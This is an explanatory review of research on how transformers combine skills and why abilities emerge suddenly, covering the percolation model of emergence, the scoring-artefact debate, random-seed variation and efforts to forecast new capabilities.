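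LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time without attention, did far worse. Several reached almost 100% accuracy on the training compositions, but none exceeded 29% on new ones.

A transformer trained on 25 random compositions became good at long ones before short ones. This also conflicts with a simple reading of the diffusion study, in which a composition becomes available only after all its parts, so short ones should come first. Short ones did come first when the training data consisted mainly of single functions, and the long-first pattern disappeared with 50 random compositions.

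The likely explanation is that random compositions are usually long. Each of the five positions has a one-in-five chance of holding the identity function, which does nothing, so compositions average four active functions and only about 6% have two or fewer. Short compositions were therefore less like this transformer's training data. Distance from the training data fits the results of both studies better than the number of skills does.

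Dick and his co-authors conclude that testing skills one at a time can understate what a model can do. A developer who tests 20 functions separately could miss thousands of combinations that the model can perform and that the right prompt might elicit. If the model hasn't learned to combine its skills, however, testing each one is enough.

The team studied written steps again in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024). A transformer had to decide whether a route existed between two points in a network of one-way links. Writing out the route helped most when the training routes were short, because the model then had to join pieces it had seen separately. In a second task, the prompt contained examples of how to cross from one region to the next. The model could follow new sequences of regions up to the longest length in its training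 data, but not longer ones. Khona and colleagues hypothesise that large language models will likewise fail on chains of reasoning longer than those they trained on.

### Combining skills through reinforcement learning

Later experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that models can sometimes handle longer combinations of skills than they have practised. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which Qu cites, also used functions on strings. Their language model handled new pairs of known functions, as well as combinations of more functions than it had met during reinforcement learning. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic functions. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

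Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result with arithmetic puzzles in which made-up symbols stood for numbers. They trained models with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. A model that had already seen worked examples with two parts improved substantially, but one that had seen only single problems did not improve, even though it had the necessary skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's finding.

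The difficulty of the first problems may account for some of the difference. As Qu found, reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, and these become rare as the chain of steps gets longer. If a model gets each step right half the time, it solves a two-step problem 25% of the time, but a five-step problem only 3% of the time. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on strings that required four functions. Training first on worked combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

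In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. But pretraining on chains had already given the model practice in following one step with another, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to combine skills from nothing.

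The type of combination also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required combining two of them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results in programming. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can often join existing pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems required a new line of reasoning.

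## Why abilities appear suddenly: the percolation model

Okawa and colleagues traced a sudden gain to the number of skills a task requires at once. Dick and his co-authors later proposed a second explanation in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025), based on how the pieces of the training data connect. It draws on percolation theory, the branch of physics that describes how scattered clusters join into one large cluster as random links accumulate. Kyogo Kawaguchi, who studies the physics of living matter at the Japanese institute RIKEN, shared first authorship with Lubana.

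### What counts as emergence

The best-known definition comes from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. As slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) summarise it, an emergent ability is present in large models but not in smaller ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition doesn't give a cause. Lubana and colleagues propose a narrower one, under which an ability is emergent, as data, computing power or model size grows, if three things happen:

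1. Performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the ability.
2. Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
3. The model learns a regularity in the process that generated the data, and the jump in the ability coincides with learning it.

The first version of the paper, by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), asked only for "nonlinear" improvement, which is easier to satisfy.

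The third condition is modeled on phase transitions in physics. When a gas condenses, many of its properties change together, and physicists track the change with a single quantity, called an order parameter, which in this case is density. The paper recommends finding similar measures for neural networks. Its main example is grammar, because a model that learns grammar should improve at every task that needs coherent sentences. The paper deliberately leaves "regularity" informal so that the definition can fit many cases, but this may also make it easy for a researcher looking back at a jump to name some regularity that fits.

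### An invented language

To test the definition, the team wrote a language with two kinds of rule. A grammar generates sentence patterns such as "adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, adjective, object". Type constraints limit which words can fill a pattern. For example, "Tall man slowly walked to short building" is valid, but a sentence in which a telephone walks is not. The actual vocabulary consists of labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496" instead of English words, so the network has to learn which words belong together from the strings alone.

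The standard version has 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided evenly into ten classes. Descriptive constraints determine which properties an entity can have, and relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with each verb. Each entity can have any of the 1,800 properties in its class, but the training data pairs it with only 15% of them, or about 270. The researchers could therefore test whether the network accepts valid pairs that never occur in training.

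The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on 128 new strings at every step. In 80% of the training data, the task was free generation, which means writing any valid sentence. The rest was split equally between unscrambling a shuffled sentence and conditional generation, which means writing a valid sentence containing certain words.

### Three phases of learning

The network started to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At the same point, it began to put more words in the right place when unscrambling.

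At about 1,000 training steps, just as the model's grammar reached its best level, its accuracy on relative constraints jumped from almost zero to almost perfect. The loss dropped suddenly on all three tasks. Soon afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improved sharply. The gain in unscrambling came from sentences that don't depend on descriptive constraints.

Until about 10,000 steps, accuracy on descriptive constraints stayed just above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. It then rose steadily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and eventually reached 30–35%.

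The authors argue that memorised pairs could not produce this result. By step 10,000, the network had seen about 320,000 descriptive sentences. If it needs to see a pair four times to memorise it, it could know at most about 5% of the valid pairs. Guessing adds 10%, so it would score at most about 15%. If seeing a pair twice is enough, the limit is about 20%. However, the network reached 30–35% after step 10,000, so it is fairer to compare it with a network that has memorised every pair in the training data, which would score about 25% by the same reasoning.

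Even that limit is not strict, because a network that wrote only memorized pairs could score higher in free generation. An appendix shows more clearly that the network had learned something about the classes themselves. It came to assign almost as high a probability to sentences with any valid pair as to sentences with pairs from training, and a much lower probability to sentences that broke the constraints.

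### From shared properties to one large cluster

The percolation model is an account of how a network could infer valid pairs that it has never met. Suppose the training data contains the pairs marked 1 in this table, which comes from the 2024 version:

| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic, so a path of three links connects "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man", even though no sentence describes a lawyer as stoic. No path connects "telephone" to "stoic".

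If D is the table written as a matrix, and Dᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, the entries of

T(n) = (DDᵀ)ⁿD

show which pairs a path can join in n rounds of inference. With n = 0 this is the original table. With n = 1, the entry for "lawyer" and "stoic" rises from 0 to 1, while the entry for "telephone" and "stoic" stays at 0 however large n becomes.

In a real class, the links accumulate as training continues. At first they form many small clusters, and the network can infer little beyond the pairs it has met. The clusters merge once a typical path keeps finding new links to follow. Let p be the share of possible links that are present, |E| the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. An entity then has about p|K| links and a property has about p|E|. A path that goes from one entity to a property and on to another entity can continue in about p|K| × p|E|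 ways. Below 1, paths tend to die out. Above 1, they multiply and a large cluster forms. The percolation threshold is therefore

p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|).

A class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible links. The threshold is 1/√162,000, or about 0.25%, so the large cluster begins to form when about 402 of those links are present.

If new links arrive at a steady rate, the number of training steps before the transition should be proportional to √(|E||K|). It should therefore grow as the number of properties raised to the power 0.5, so four times as many properties should double it.

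The theory predicts a bend in the curve, because just above the threshold the large cluster starts from almost nothing and grows in proportion to p − p_c. This matches the gradual climb of the third phase but is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires discontinuous improvement. The percolation model does not explain the most abrupt change in the experiment, the jump in relative constraints at about 1,000 steps.

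### How well the prediction fits

Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties and plotted accuracy against the number of training steps divided by the square root of the number of properties. For descriptive constraints in free generation, the curves all bent at approximately the same place, as predicted, and they still did when the researchers doubled the number of entities or reduced the number of classes to two. Also as expected, adding descriptive properties did not delay the learning of grammar or relative constraints.

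However, the largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, which should delay the transition by a factor of 1.6. An exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would give a factor of 1.8, and the two are hard to distinguish by looking at how well the curves align.

Unscrambling did not fit. Its exponent was about 1.5, so the same increase in properties would delay the transition by a factor of about 4.2. A separate method, fitting two straight lines to each curve and locating the bend, gave 1.4. With 1,800 entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. In the 2024 version, the authors say they have no explanation but suspect interference from other mechanisms the network must learn for unscrambling. The main text of the conference version leaves out the rise.

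The model also poorly predicts when the transition happens, as opposed to how it shifts. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so each batch supplies about 32 links. The ten classes need about 4,000 links in total, which the network would see in roughly 130 steps, but the transition came at about 10,000 steps. Most of this gap would disappear if a pair had to be seen four times to count as a link, as the memorisation estimate assumes. But links would then not accumulate at a steady rate, and the predicted exponent would be closer to 1 than to 0.5.

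### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergence is mostly an artefact of how researchers score models, an argument outlined in slides from the ReFORM Reading Group. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, but a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. As the chance per token rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Multiplicative emergence involves the same arithmetic. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that, in Schaeffer's analysis, most apparent jumps disappeared under smoother scores.

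Lubana and colleagues reply that a smooth score is useful only if it measures progress on the task. For example, the correct answer to 10 + 11 is 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit wrong by one, so a score based on the distance between digits rates them equally, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. This example shows that a smooth score can be misleading, but not that a better score would change suddenly. The numerical distance from 21 is also smooth, and it correctly ranks 22 above 11.

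Their other two arguments are stronger. Schaeffer's model assumes that the loss on each token falls smoothly, but the evidence for smooth improvement comes from averages over many tokens, which can hide sudden changes in a few. Jumps also occur in continuous scores. In the invented language, the loss itself fell suddenly when the network learned relative constraints, and all-or-nothing scoring can't explain that. The evidence is weaker for descriptive constraints, where the drop in loss on the narrower tasks was so small that it was visible only in a magnified plot.

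Scoring can therefore create a jump, but it did not create the clearest one in this experiment. Schaeffer's argument is also mostly about comparisons between models of different sizes, while the percolation experiments follow one small network as it trains.

### Chance in language models

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) dispute both sides. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

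The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. They also appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million weights. The team reset part of its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies learned the answer format and others scored close to zero. A version three times as large learned the format every time.

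The percolation experiments averaged results over only three seeds per setting, and the timing of emergence varied little between seeds. The small variation may be due to the task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models that Dick and his co-authors had suggested for future tests of their idea. Across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly but at very different times. All the models with 160 or 410 million weights acquired it, but some of the smaller ones never did.

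Baherwani and colleagues also identified a cause. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 attention heads (the units that select which earlier tokens to use) from just after a jump and imposed them on the model from just before it, which recovered most of the gain. This supports the idea that a jump occurs when a model learns some specific structure. But the bottleneck here was finding the right attention pattern, and they did not test whether links in the data had reached a threshold.

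Other researchers have developed theories based on percolation. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) uses it to model the data from which networks learn features. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* applies it to parts of the network that merge during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a model of the link between data regularities and sudden learning as one of several solvable models. None of these works shows that a percolation threshold determines when a large language model acquires an ability.

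### Predicting a jump in advance

Lubana and colleagues write that frameworks for managing AI risk, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, assume that people can anticipate what a system will be able to do. Knowing what causes emergence would make that assumption more realistic.

Their definition offers limited help with an ability that nobody has seen before. To apply it, a researcher looks for what several suddenly improving tasks have in common, then designs a test for that regularity and uses it to follow other training runs. This can't start until the first jump has happened. The authors knew the relevant regularities in their invented language because they had written them, but a regulator worried about a new dangerous ability would have neither that knowledge nor an earlier jump to study.

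Researchers can give useful warning that an ability is about to appear if they know what to look for. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and predicted when each would learn to copy repeated sequences. The predictions relied on an attention head that attends to the previous token, which earlier research had identified as a component of this ability. This head appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

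The warning sign could also give false alarms. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for something other than copying, then prevented ten networks from learning to copy, and the sign still appeared in all ten. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in copying itself, removed these false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities whose precursors are already known.

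Researchers have tried to forecast the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes two attempts from 2024. PassUntil measures success rates finely enough to detect slight progress in small models. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on a task, which makes the ability emerge at a smaller scale, and used the shift to estimate when it would emerge without fine-tuning. Both methods require choosing the task first. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts for particular tasks have also been much noisier than forecasts of the overall loss.

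The effect of random seeds also makes regulation harder. A developer can't afford to train a very large model many times, so even a good theory may give only the probability that the next model will have an ability. Rules that depend on such forecasts would still need tests during and after training.
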